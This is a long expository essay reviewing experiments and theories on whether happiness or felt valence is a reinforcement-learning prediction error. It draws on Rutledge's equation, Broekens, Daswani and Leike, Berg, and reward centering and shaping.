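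This is a problem for the claim that happiness follows reward prediction errors, at least if reward means points. The points influenced what people chose but had little influence on how happy they were. When the car less likely to win was the better bet because its prize was larger, people picked it 61% of the time in the stable task and 76% in the volatile one. One could reply that people found winning the race rewarding, whatever the prize. But anyone who identifies feeling with reward prediction error would still have to explain why the reward in that error isn't the one people were trying to get.

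Blain and Rutledge propose that happiness follows whatever people need to learn. Their task showed the prizes on the screen, so people had nothing to learn about them. They expect reward prediction errors to affect happiness in a task where people have to learn how large the rewards are. This explanation would suit a version of the identity claim in which feeling is the error that the learner actually uses. It fits the original gambling game less well, because that game showed both the odds and the amounts, and money still affected happiness.

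### Counting wins

The last row of the table is a further difficulty. It uses no estimates or errors, just a fading record of wins and losses, and it is 34 points worse than the best equation in the stable task and 35 points better in the volatile one. The reviewers who read Blain and Rutledge's paper before publication had suspected something like this, and asked whether the favoured equation was "basically just counting wins". It would be if the estimated probability and the probability error had the same weight, since

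w × P + w × (win − P) = w × win.

The two weights differed. In the stable task they were 0.74 for the probability and 1.32 for the error, so by the same accounting as before, the error explains 0.58 of the 1.32 and winning explains the other 0.74. In the volatile task the weights were 0.94 and 1.14, so the error explains only 0.20 of the 1.14. Blain and Rutledge also found that people in the stable task were less happy than their record of wins would predict when they had expected to win, though the correlation was only −0.06. They found no significant effect in the volatile task. They suggest that people have no firm expectations just after the cars swap roles, so there is little for a result to contradict.

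I would not take the wins-and-losses equation as proof that expectations are irrelevant. In the stable task, expectations hardly change. A person who knows the odds expects to win about 80% of the time, so a win is always an error of about +0.2 and a loss an error of about −0.8. An equation with one weight for wins and another for losses can therefore reproduce the effect of these errors without a term for expectations. This is the same problem as in the smartphone data.

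The ratings are also weak evidence of where good results end and bad ones begin. Blain and Rutledge fitted an equation in which each person has their own dividing line, with results above it raising happiness and results below it lowering happiness. The line averaged 14 or 15 points, although people won an average of 25.5 points per race in the stable task and 22.6 in the volatile one. They conclude that winning nothing is unpleasant, which is very likely true, but the ratings do little to pin down the line. Moving it up by one point reduces the effect of every race by the same amount. Because the effects of old races fade, the total reduction soon levels off, and with a forgetting factor of 0.6 it reaches 97% of its limit by the seventh race. After that, a slightly higher constant w0 makes up for it almost perfectly, so only the first rating or two can be used to separate the dividing line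 from the constant. This equation also had among the worst fits of all those they tried.

The same trade-off affects another of their findings, that losses had a stronger effect than wins. Every race is either a win or a loss, so the ratings show how far apart the two are, but give much less information about how far each is from neutral.

### The first few outcomes

Each expectation so far has come from the options in front of the player. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues, 2021, with Rutledge as a co-author) used the same choice between a sure amount and a gamble, but defined a player's expectation as the average of everything the player had received up to that point.

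This gives early outcomes a large influence. The first outcome makes up the whole average after one trial, half of it after two and a third after three, while the hundredth outcome never makes up more than a hundredth. Because the equation adds up these expectations over time, a good start keeps raising mood long afterwards. Keren and colleagues call this the primacy model.

The primacy model was tested by predicting each rating from the ratings before it. Its median squared error was about 4% lower than the standard equation's among 60 people who played the usual random game (0.0165 against 0.0171, one-sided p = 0.03). The advantage was about 9% among 89 people whose game had long runs of positive and negative prediction errors, and about 14% among 80 people whose game adjusted itself to push their mood up and down as far as possible. The primacy model also did better for 72 adolescents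 in a brain scanner, including those with depression.

The small advantage in the random game is easy to doubt, but the results for the other versions are stronger. The "expectation" there is the average of past rewards, so it measures how well someone has been doing, and it had a larger weight than the prediction error. If the equation is right, people who have won a lot per trial are happier for it. The original experiment seemed to rule out something close to this, because happiness did not rise with earnings.

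Keren and colleagues don't claim that early events simply matter more than recent ones, because the latest outcome still enters their equation through the prediction error. They also note that an equivalent form of the equation might suggest another interpretation. Other results also count against their conclusion. *Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect* reports that people felt better after more positive prediction errors, and found no evidence that their average rate of earning made a difference. In *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making*, both expected value and prediction error made people's feelings more positive, as in Rutledge's equation. These studies don't settle whether a good average makes people happy, and Keren and colleagues' sessions lasted at most 40 minutes.

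### The answer depends on the question

Parr and colleagues applied their method to two experiments and got very different answers. They also included a third possibility, which they call *counterfactual comparison*, that people compare their result with what another choice would have brought. An investor whose shares rise by 2% might be pleased if the alternative fell by 10% and annoyed if it rose by 20%, whatever they had expected.

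In the first experiment, 101 people repeatedly chose between two abstract images, each of which could win or lose them up to $5. They saw the results of both images and occasionally rated how they felt. Prediction error explained about 50% of the overall pattern of effects on these ratings, counterfactual comparison 24% and reward 18%, with a small part left unexplained. Prediction error's lead over reward was fairly secure, but its lead over counterfactual comparison was not.

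These results support the TD account. The contribution of reward came mainly from the moment of choice, when people felt better if they had picked an image that usually paid well. A TD learner would also have a positive error at that point, because its forecast has just improved. Once the result appeared, there was no clear sign that reward mattered except in comparison with something else. People compared the result with what they had expected from the image they chose. They also seemed to compare it with a standard that Bennett and colleagues had proposed, the average of the two images' results weighted by how likely the person was to choose each image. This average can be calculated only after both results are known, so it isn't the V(s) that the learner held beforehand.

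The second experiment had 191 people, and each image now either won or lost them $2. The rating question also changed, and people now reported how the image or the result had made them feel. Reward now explained 71% of the effects, counterfactual comparison 9% and prediction error only 4%.

Parr and colleagues had predicted a shift towards reward, because the new question draws attention to what the person received. Someone asked how losing $2 made them feel can easily answer "bad", which may describe the loss more than the feeling. But the question also asks about the result alone, so people shouldn't have included their earlier feelings about the choice, and the earlier explanation of why reward might matter to a TD learner doesn't apply. Both the question and the payments changed between the experiments, so we can't say how much each contributed. Still, two reasonable ways of asking people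 how they feel can give opposite answers about whether feelings are prediction errors.

### Missing two dollars and winning five cents

Parr and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to changing expectations without changing outcomes. At the start of each trial, 421 people saw a box containing a win or a loss of $2. They then chose between two images, which paid −5, 0 or +5 cents. Half the time they received the result of their image, and half the time the contents of the box, whatever they had chosen.

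Suppose the box contains +$2. The player can expect about $1, so getting 5 cents from the image is an error of about −$0.95. If the box contains −$2, the player can expect to lose about $1, so losing 5 cents is an error of about +$0.95. If feelings follow the error in dollars, the player should feel much better in the second case.

People felt worse about a result from an image if they had just missed a $2 win in the box than if they had just escaped a $2 loss, as prediction errors imply. But the effect of the box was small, at −0.14 standard deviations, compared with +0.47 for the few cents from the image. On these figures, people felt better winning 5 cents after missing $2 than losing 5 cents after escaping a $2 loss, which is the opposite of what the prediction errors in dollars imply.

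Expectations influence how the same outcome feels, but the effect is far smaller than the dollar amounts would suggest. A defender of prediction error might say that people don't measure reward in dollars, and that winning or losing matters more to them than the amount. The car races also suggest this. But the theory predicts less the more freely we choose the units after seeing the ratings.

This experiment was mainly meant to test whether feelings influence later choices. All the images had the same chances of paying out, although the players didn't know this. Players tended to return to images that had paid well and to images that had left them feeling good, and the effect of feelings was, if anything, larger (0.51, against 0.29 for payouts). In the equation that shows this, feelings act as rewards, so people learn how good each image usually makes them feel and prefer the ones that make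 them feel better. If feelings were TD errors, we would expect them instead to correct the estimates people use to choose.

### Value or a change in value?

An earlier version of the same paper, *Affective Valence Represents Value During Reinforcement Learning*, drew the stronger conclusion that a feeling represents the value of whatever caused it. *Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning* reports three related studies that tested this with classical conditioning, in which people learn that one thing signals another without having to choose anything. The studies consistently found that feelings followed value rather than changes in value. The paper also reports that more optimistic expectations can make people feel better about the outcome. A simple prediction-error account implies the opposite, since a higher expectation makes the same outcome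 more disappointing.

Feelings could still depend on more than reward alone. In his dissertation, *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, Parr (2026) argues that a feeling reflects how desirable something is relative to a point of comparison. He presents the conditioning studies as initial evidence that this relative value is different from the TD error, the signal that drives learning. This possibility matters because much of the evidence for prediction errors is also evidence for comparisons in general.

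Researchers have also measured *emotion prediction errors*, the difference between how an outcome feels and how the person expected it to feel. Heffner and colleagues (2025) found that these errors and reward prediction errors are associated with different electrical signals in the brain while people make social decisions. *Emotion and prediction errors* (Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, December 2025) questioned how much of this depends on the errors. When Heffner's team put outcomes and errors into the same model, reward outcomes and reward prediction errors both helped to predict what people did. The emotion people felt also helped, but the emotion prediction error did not.

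This may be because the feeling already includes the prediction error, as Heffner's team had noted. If winning £5 feels wonderful because you expected nothing, subtracting your expectation again adds no information. Or the feeling may not include an error, and errors may have seemed to matter only because they correlate with the feeling. Vollberg and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The identity claim requires the first to be true, and we can't tell from this study whether it is.

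### An experiment that could settle it

Blain and Rutledge cite a report that prediction errors about exam results influence students' emotions, so the effect of surprise isn't confined to gambling games. To separate the effect of the error from that of the result, we need to compare students who got the same grade but expected different ones. For example, if two students both get 70%, but one expected 60% and the other 80%, their prediction errors are opposite.

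A laboratory version could use two images, one that people have learned usually pays £10 and another that usually pays £2. Occasionally, the first would pay £8 and the second £4. The £8 should feel better if feelings about the result follow reward, but the £4 should feel better if they follow prediction error, because it is £2 more than expected and the £8 is £2 less. Both images could also sometimes pay £6, which would show the effect of expectation for the same outcome.

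Every payment in this game is a gain, so expectations are well above zero, unlike in the smartphone game or the box experiment, where wins and losses of $2 averaged out to zero. The prediction-error account therefore makes the risky prediction that the £8 should feel bad, not just less good than £10 would have. To test this, researchers would need unstandardised ratings on a scale with a clearly marked neutral point.

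Experimenters should ask about the image when it appears and about the payment when it arrives, to separate the trial's two prediction errors. They should also hide what the other image would have paid, so that players can't compare their result with it, and use both of Parr and colleagues' questions. Players might then say that the £8 felt good, and better than a £4 payment that was twice what they had expected. If they said so in response to both questions, it would be hard to maintain that their feeling when the money arrived was the prediction error.

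## Who holds that felt valence is temporal-difference error, and why?

Even if the £8 payment felt good to players who had expected £10, prediction errors could still influence feelings, since the £8 might have felt even better to players who had expected £2. Writers on this subject often switch between claims of different strength, namely that one thing causes another, models it, or is identical to it. A thermometer illustrates all three. Heating a gas causes the mercury in the thermometer to rise. The height of the mercury is a good model of the gas's temperature, at least within a certain range. But the temperature of the gas is the average energy of its moving molecules, so one cannot change without the other.

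One can claim that prediction errors cause changes in feeling, that they are a good model of feeling, or that they are feeling. The last is the *identity claim*. If errors only cause feelings, a brain under anaesthetic might compute an error that nobody feels, and a drug might produce a feeling without any error. In its plain form, the identity claim rules out both. Rutledge and colleagues argued for a model of happiness and some role for errors in producing it. Other authors have claimed more, though not all of them have claimed as much as people suppose.

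### Joy, distress, hope and fear

Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for quantities inside a reinforcement learner that behave as emotions do. They define joy after a step as

J = (r + V(s') − V(s)) × (1 − P),

where P is the probability of the move from s to s', and a negative J is distress. This is the TD error without the discount factor, multiplied by a number that makes unlikely outcomes more intense. Hope and fear are just V(s), the value of the current state, with hope above zero and fear below it.

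They tested these definitions on a simulated agent that collected rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants, who show joy by about three months and fear at seven or eight. The agent's joy faded when the same reward kept coming, and its fear also faded over time. Joy and distress became stronger when the researchers made the results of the agent's actions more random. They could not confirm another pattern from the psychological literature, that lower expectations reduce hope and make later joy or distress more intense.

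Some of this follows from the algebra. A learner builds its values out of errors, so if its values start at zero, it must have an error before it can have any hope or fear, regardless of what infants do. The simulations are a reason to call the error "joy" and not "hope". Jacobs and colleagues, who claim that their model is a good one, use them for little else.

In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) makes the bolder claim that all emotions are "manifestations" of TD errors. A manifestation could be an effect of the error or the error itself. But Broekens also writes that the valence and intensity of an emotional episode are the sign and size of the adjustment a learner makes, which is an identity claim about the valence of emotions.

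He argues from parallels between emotions and TD errors. Both arise when something that matters to the individual changes, and both alter what the individual does next. He also argues that felt valence cannot be reward, because someone who loses half of a one-million fortune and someone who wins their first half million end up with the same amount of money but opposite feelings. Joy and TD errors also both fade as good things become familiar, whereas the value of a good situation stays high.

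For the same reason, Broekens dropped the earlier definition of hope and fear. If hope were value, an agent that had learned everything about a rich environment would be full of hope forever. The old definition also depends on where the designer sets zero. The first robot values the shed at 19.47 and would feel hope there, while the second values it at −0.53 and would feel fear, although the two behave identically.

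In the new theory, fear is a negative TD error that occurs in imagination. Broekens describes his wife gripping their six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine. She imagines the boy falling, which lowers her estimate of future reward. She feels this as fear even though she knows nothing has happened. The boy doesn't imagine falling and isn't afraid. In simulations of an agent walking along a slippery cliff, fear defined this way grew as the agent got closer to the edge and as it imagined more possible futures. Broekens leaves comparison with measured human emotions to future work.

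Broekens makes two qualifications that matter for the identity claim. One is that pain is not an emotion but an unpleasant feeling with a fixed meaning, and that it is part of the reward, as are hunger, sweetness and gentle touch. His theory therefore explains why someone is distressed when a toothache suddenly gets worse, but not why the ache itself is unpleasant. If aches feel bad because of what they contribute to reward, some felt valence comes from reward itself rather than from prediction error, and we still need to know where the zero point of reward lies.

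Broekens also says that machines which use reinforcement learning only simulate emotions, much as a weather simulation doesn't produce rain. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that joy is identical to TD error, because a program that computes a TD error really has one, just as a calculator really adds. If such a program has no joy, joy must be more than the error. Broekens says that emotions are grounded in the body, so he may think that only an error about the needs of a living body is an emotion.

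### Regret as a variation on the error

In *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*, Broekens and Dai (2019) tried to extend the theory to a more complicated emotion. Their agent learned a maze with a candy worth 20 at the end of one arm and a target worth 30 at the end of the other. Once it reliably went for the target, they reduced the target's reward to 29, 10 or −30. In their model, the regret attached to an action is the value of the best action available at that point minus the value of the action taken, with both values calculated after the agent encounters the reduced reward.

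Suppose the agent turns towards the target and finds 10. If we ignore discounting, the error is 10 − 30 = −20, but the regret is only 20 − 10 = 10, because the candy would have brought 20. If the agent finds 29, the error is −1 and there is no regret, because the target was still the better choice.

This fits the way people talk about regret, but it also shows that regret is different from the error. An agent can have a negative error and nothing to regret, because to calculate regret it has to compare the action it took with one it didn't take. The location of the regret also depended on how the agent revised its values afterwards. With one method, the regret fell on the last step before the target, and with another it spread back to the start. With a third, in which the agent imagined many journeys from each point, most of the regret fell on the fork in the maze. Broekens and Dai take this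 last result as evidence for the theory because a person would also place the regret there. It might be better evidence that regret needs imagination in addition to an error.

### Daswani and Leike's definition

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike start from four requirements for a measure of happiness. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them should make no difference (*scaling*). The measure should depend only on information that the agent has (*subjectivity*). It should allow comparisons between different agents (*commensurability*). And it should match data about people (*agreement*).

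They then define an agent's happiness at each step as

r + γV(h') − V(h),

where h is everything that has happened to the agent so far, h' is the same history with the latest step added, and V is the agent's own estimate. If this number is positive the agent is happy, and if it is negative the agent is unhappy. This is the TD error, except that it uses the whole history and so also works when the agent can't tell from a single observation what state it is in.

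The definition does best on subjectivity. Daswani and Leike point out that the version by Jacobs and colleagues fails this test because it uses the objective probability of a move, which the agent may not know. In the orchard, every move is certain, so P = 1 and J = 0. Under that version, the robot would get no joy from its first apple, even though the apple was worth 2 more than it had estimated.

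The definition only partly meets the scaling requirement. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the sign of the agent's happiness unchanged once it has adjusted its estimates, but makes every error ten times larger. For the same reason, the definition fails the commensurability requirement. Two robots that behave identically might have errors of 2 and 20, and there is no fact about which is happier. Daswani and Leike suggest that one agent could use its own estimates to work out how happy it would be in the other's position, but they admit that each might then conclude that the other is happier. Their test of agreement, a comparison with the smartphone ratings, was inconclusive.

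They split happiness into two parts, which they call *payout* and *good news*:

happiness = (r − E[r]) + γ(V(h') − E[V(h')])

E is what the agent expected just before the step. Payout is how much the reward exceeds expectation, and good news is how much the agent's view of the future has improved. In their example, Mary is on a budget flight that charges for drinks, and an attendant gives her one for free. As she starts to drink it, the crew announce that the engines have failed.

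Suppose Mary values the drink at 2 and expected nothing, so the payout is +2, and the announcement lowers her estimate of the future from 100 to 10. With γ = 0.9, the good-news term is 0.9 × (10 − 100) = −81, and her happiness is −79. If Mary has always been afraid of flying and already estimated her future at 12, the good-news term is only 0.9 × (10 − 12) = −1.8, and her happiness is +0.2. Daswani and Leike accept this result and say that a Mary who expected the crash is happy that she at least got a free drink.

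It is hard to believe that she would feel good. Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness can still be useful if it doesn't describe how she feels. They say at the outset that they disregard whether anyone consciously experiences this happiness. They also write "pleasure = reward ≠ happiness", which separates the pleasure of the drink from the happiness it brings. They therefore don't hold that felt valence is TD error. Their definition covers only happiness, and they treat pleasure and pain as reward.

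### An agent that knows its world

The best-known consequence of the definition is that an agent with correct estimates has an expected happiness of zero. If V(h) is the true expected total of discounted future reward, it equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of what follows, E[r + γV(h')]. Expected happiness is E[r + γV(h')] − V(h), which is therefore zero.

A fully informed agent can still feel something, and it may not know what will happen next. Suppose the tree in the orchard is bare one day in ten and the robot knows this. It expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 from each visit. Its error is +0.2 on each of the nine good days and −1.8 on the bad one, so the errors add up to zero. A fully informed agent would have an error of zero at every step only in a world without chance.

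Daswani and Leike see a parallel in the *hedonic treadmill*, the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as winning the lottery or becoming paralysed. On their account, people learn what to expect, and their average error returns to zero. The theorem doesn't explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'. Daswani and Leike suggest a biological cause, or that people learn to call different levels "feeling happy".

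An agent can also keep its errors away from zero by estimating values wrongly. If the robot fixed all its values at 0 and never revised them, its error at every step would equal its reward, and it would always be happy. But its values would no longer mark the orchard as worth visiting. Daswani and Leike conclude that an agent that makes itself happier through pessimism will act badly, and that pessimism sometimes fails to make it happier at all, because a pessimist may never discover the best part of its world.

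Two robots that do exactly the same things can also differ in happiness because their value estimates assume different behaviour. Suppose both wait in the shed half the time and walk to the orchard the other half. One uses a method called SARSA, which bases its values on what it actually does. It values the shed at 16.21, and its errors there are −0.62 when it waits and +0.62 when it walks, so they average zero. The other uses Q-learning, which estimates what the best possible behaviour would bring. It values the shed at 19.47, and its errors there are −0.95 when it waits and 0 when it walks. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that has learned the values of the best possible behaviour has an expected happiness of zero or less.

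The theorem depends on the exact form of the error. A 10% chance of winning 10 has an expected value of 1, so the error is +9 for a win and −1 for a loss, which averages zero. Jacobs and colleagues multiply each error by (1 − P), where P is the probability of the outcome that occurs. This gives +8.1 and −0.1, with an average of +0.72. On their definition, long shots are pleasant on balance and small risks of disaster are unpleasant, even for someone who knows the odds. That may be closer to how people feel about lottery tickets.

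### Berg's argument from learning

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, makes the identity claim without reservations. His argument has four steps:

1. A system that learns has goals, and it has to evaluate whether its actions brought it closer to them or further away.
2. The evaluation must have a sign, since its size alone wouldn't tell the system which way to change.
3. The sign cannot be separated from its felt character, because they are the same property.
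4. Valence is therefore *goal-relative prediction error*, seen from the inside.

Berg gives the TD error as the form this evaluation takes in reinforcement learning. For systems that learn from examples, he gives the *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each of the system's adjustable numbers would affect its total error, or *loss*. He doesn't equate valence with surprise, since a windfall is both surprising and pleasant. His quantity isn't quite δ either, because he holds that a fully expected penalty still feels bad.

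Berg isn't the first to connect feeling with prediction error in general. He discusses Joffily and Coricelli's theory that valence is positive when free energy, roughly the mismatch between a system's model and its input, is falling. He objects that this theory treats error as something to minimise whatever its direction, and that its framework applies even to systems that don't learn. In his own theory, only errors that serve learning are felt. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target, but an engineer fixed its response in advance, so Berg concludes that it feels nothing.

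Even before feeling comes in, Berg's argument has a problem, because it depends on the sign of a gradient showing whether things went well or badly, and the sign shows only the direction of the correction. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a number w, the input is 2, and the right answer is 6. If w is 2, the program outputs 4, the squared error is 4, and the gradient is −8, so raising w would reduce the error. If w is 4, the program outputs 8, the squared error is again 4, and the gradient is +8, so lowering w would reduce the error. The gradients have opposite signs even though the two outputs are equally bad. The TD error does distinguish better from worse, so Berg's argument has to rely on that case.

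### From "signed" to "felt"

Berg's first answer to why a signed error should be felt at all is an inference to the best explanation. People could once have insisted that heat and molecular motion were separate things that always went together, but scientists stopped treating them as separate because one property explained everything the two were supposed to explain. In Berg's view, signed evaluation and felt valence also have the same structure and the same role in guiding behaviour, and no observation requires us to separate them, so the burden of argument falls on anyone who thinks they are two things.

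This argument would be strong if the structures matched, but in Parr and colleagues' second experiment and in the conditioning studies, feelings tracked reward or value more closely than prediction errors. Those studies have weaknesses, but they are still observations of the kind that Berg says do not exist.

His second answer is that nobody can coherently describe a signed evaluation that lacks feeling. On his account, a system that registers an outcome as bad for its goal, and uses this to learn to avoid it, already has a negative feeling. Denying this, he argues, strips words such as "good", "bad" and "away from" of their meaning.

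But a thermostat also registers that a room is too cold and acts to change it. If the meaning of the sign were enough for feeling, the thermostat would feel cold. Berg says it doesn't, because it doesn't learn. If so, learning has to add whatever makes the error felt. Suppose an engineer sets the first robot's learning rate, α, to zero. On the day of the bare tree, it still computes an error of −2, with the same relation to its goal, but it no longer changes its estimates. According to Berg's theory, the robot no longer has the feeling it had before. That may be true, but the sign can't explain the difference, because it hasn't changed.

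Berg could reply that the feeling is the whole process of evaluating and updating, not the error value. That is more defensible, but it is a different theory from the claim that valence is an error, and Berg would have to argue for the role it gives to learning. It also fits poorly with the original gambling experiments, in which players had nothing to learn.

His evidence from the brain has a similar weakness. Berg argues that evaluation and feeling are inseparable, because damage to the insula impairs both bodily awareness and feelings. We would expect this if evaluation and feeling were identical, but also if one caused the other. His most striking case is an experiment by Bingel and colleagues with the painkiller remifentanil. The dose and the painful heat stayed the same, but people who expected relief got twice as much benefit from the drug, while those who expected to get worse got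 none.

Expectation clearly affected the pain here, but in the opposite direction to a prediction error, since the pain moved towards what people expected. If the feeling were a prediction error, people who expected a lot of relief would be disappointed by an ordinary amount, and people who expected the worst would be pleasantly surprised. Berg cites a finding that negative expectations amplify pain signals as far down as the spinal cord. This could reconcile the result with the theory, since expectation might change the signal before the brain compares it with anything. But in that case the experiment shows that expectation can alter the body's pain signal, but not whether the resulting feeling is an error.

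Another objection draws on Berridge and Robinson's distinction between *wanting* and *liking*. Depleting dopamine removes an animal's drive to get food but leaves its pleasure in eating largely intact. Berg replies that wanting and liking are two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling. But he admits it is an open question whether liking involves a comparison with a goal in the formal sense. This is a large concession, because liking the taste of sugar is one of the clearest cases of felt valence.

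### Schroeder on pleasure and desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder came to a related view from the theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). According to Metapsychology's review of the book, he rejects both what he calls the Standard Theory of desire and the Hedonic Theory. He treats motivation, pleasure and reward as three aspects of desire. He mostly uses "reward" in the psychologist's sense of something that reinforces behaviour, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

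Schroeder holds that pleasure represents a change in how far our desires are satisfied, according to Canadian Book Review Annual's summary of *Three Faces of Desire*. The change is relative to what we expected. Someone who wanted a pay rise, was sure of getting £3,000 and gets £1,000 is displeased because, although better off than before, they are worse off than they expected.

This is close to the TD error, with desires in place of a reward number, and its zero point is also where things go as expected. But a representation can be wrong. A football fan who hears a false report that her team has won feels real pleasure, but it represents an improvement that hasn't happened, because her desire is no better satisfied than before. Schroeder can also treat pleasure as separate from the signal that drives learning, whereas Berg identifies the two. An experiment in which people learned from an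 error that gave them no pleasure would therefore be a serious problem for Berg but not obviously for Schroeder.

Schroeder still needs to explain why this representation feels like anything, since a spreadsheet can also represent a change in desire satisfaction. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Schroeder's reading of the science deep but narrow, focused on literatures he thinks support his view.

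### Mood as a running average of errors

A mood can last all day, whereas a TD error lasts for one step. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose that mood tracks whether rewards in general are getting better or worse. Positive errors raise mood and negative errors lower it, so Berg describes mood in their theory as a running average of recent errors. If each new error makes up half of the average, a single error of +2 followed by errors of zero gives moods of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the person stays in a good mood for a while after things start going as expected.

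Eldar and colleagues think mood is useful for learning. When spring comes, every tree has more fruit, and an animal that learned about each tree separately would have to be surprised by every one. If the first few surprises put the animal in a good mood, and the mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, the animal will raise its expectations faster.

Eldar and Niv tested part of this by having people play two games with slot machines that were about equally good. Between the games, people won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune. Among those who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines from the second game, which they had played in a better mood, while losers preferred the machines from the first. This is evidence that mood changes how much people learn from a reward. On this account, errors affect mood, which in turn affects later errors. Eldar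 and colleagues list the relation between moods and brief emotions as an open question, so they are not offering a theory of what it is to feel good.

Eldar and colleagues also describe how errors could stay negative for a long time. Suppose rewards of +1 and −1 are equally likely, and someone learns from good surprises at a rate of 0.3 but from bad ones at 0.1. Their expectation settles at 0.5, where the two kinds of correction balance. Good outcomes then produce errors of +0.5 and bad ones produce errors of −1.5, for an average of −0.5. Daswani and Leike's theorem doesn't apply because this person's estimate never becomes correct. Eldar and colleagues suggest that something like this may contribute to depression, in which case depression would go with expectations that are too high.

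The mood model in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* adds up feedback and expected value over time, with a separate weight for each. This amounts to a running total of prediction errors only if the weights are equal and opposite. Like the happiness equation, the model also has a constant for each person's baseline.

### Mood as integrated advantage

Bennett and colleagues propose a different quantity. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value of what the agent might have done in the same state:

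A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and then acting as usual. Mood is a fading sum of these advantages, so it reflects whether the agent has been doing better than it usually would. For the robot that waits half the time and bases its values on what it does, the advantage of walking is +0.62, the same as its TD error, because its world is deterministic.

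The two theories make different predictions when people find out what they missed. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose either of two images and expects nothing from them. The chosen image pays $1, and the person then sees that the other would have paid $5. The prediction error is +$1, so a running average of errors should go up. But the two results average $3, which is $2 more than the person got, so mood as Bennett and colleagues understand it should fall. Parr and colleagues found signs of both comparisons in their first experiment. The regret in Broekens and Dai's maze resembles the second comparison, but it uses the best action instead of the average one.

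A wheel of fortune is harder to explain with advantage, because the player makes no choice. The only possible action always has an advantage of zero, so if mood strictly followed advantage, winning or losing $7 wouldn't have changed anyone's mood, but it did change the mood of the less stable players. One possible explanation is that people have to estimate an action's advantage and use the prediction error as their estimate, since the average error after an action equals its advantage. The winner's mood would then improve because they treat good luck like a good decision.

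## When does adding a constant to every reward leave the error unchanged?

The designer had subtracted 2 from every reward the second orchard robot received, yet both robots had an error of −2 on the day of the bare tree. The shift cancels out whenever the task never ends and the learner has had time to adjust its estimates. If either condition fails, the shift can change the error, sometimes by its full amount.

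### Tasks that never end

Suppose a designer adds c to every reward in a continuing task, and γ is below 1. From any state, the agent can now expect the same rewards as before plus an extra c at every step. The extra rewards are worth

c + γc + γ²c + ... = c/(1 − γ),

whatever the state and whatever the agent does. Every value therefore rises by c/(1 − γ), and the new error is

δ_new = (r + c) + γ[V(s') + c/(1 − γ)] − [V(s) + c/(1 − γ)]

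= δ + c − (1 − γ) × c/(1 − γ)

= δ.

The proof holds for any r and s', so it covers both lucky and unlucky steps. The estimates don't have to be correct either, as long as both have risen by c/(1 − γ).

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* states that if a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number k and then adds c, the adjusted values are kV + c/(1 − γ) and the error becomes kδ, which has the same sign as δ.

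Some learners don't discount at all. They keep an estimate of the average reward per step, r̄, and use the error

δ = r − r̄ + V(s') − V(s).

V(s) now measures how much more than the average the agent can expect to collect starting from s. Adding c to every reward raises both r and r̄ by c, so c cancels and V stays the same. The first robot's rewards alternate between 1 and 3, so r̄ is 2, and the orchard is worth 1 more than the shed. When the tree is bare, the error is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. The second robot's rewards alternate between −1 and 1, so r̄ is 0, and its error is −1 − 0 − 1 = −2.

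*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to learners that do discount. These learners subtract a running estimate of the average reward from each reward before computing the error. The paper shows why this helps with the example of an agent that moves around a loop of three states and gets 3 for one of the moves and 0 for the other two. At γ = 0.9, the state before the rewarded move has a value of 11.07. Of this, 10 is the average reward of 1 divided by 1 − γ, which is the same in every state and so doesn't help the agent choose between them. Only the remaining 1.07 is specific to this state. At γ = 0.99, the shared part grows to 100, but the remainder is still about 1.

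The team also tested how shifting the rewards affects a learner. Their agent accepted or rejected jobs in a queue and earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each accepted job, depending on its priority. They ran five versions of the task, adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The same policies are best in all five, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across them. With reward centering, the learning curves were nearly the same. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering on a wider range of programs and found that it raised the rate of reward in simulated robot-control tasks, with average gains of about 9% to 158%.

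Animals may track something like r̄. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) mentions a proposal that learning with an average reward explains how brief bursts of dopamine interact with its slowly changing background level. If so, a brain could adjust to a general improvement by changing one number, without revising its estimate of every situation.

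### Reward shaping

Designers often give a learner extra rewards for making progress, since it may take very long to find a distant goal by chance. The danger is that the learner will collect the extra rewards and neglect the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a way to avoid this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

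F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over two steps, the extra rewards come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀),

because the potential of the state in the middle cancels. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, after T steps what remains is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to nothing, and the second depends only on where the agent started. The extra rewards therefore can't affect which policy is best. According to De Asis and colleagues, Ng's team also proved that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee in every task.

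Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the same potential. If Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, the shaping term F equals c. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out this connection in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

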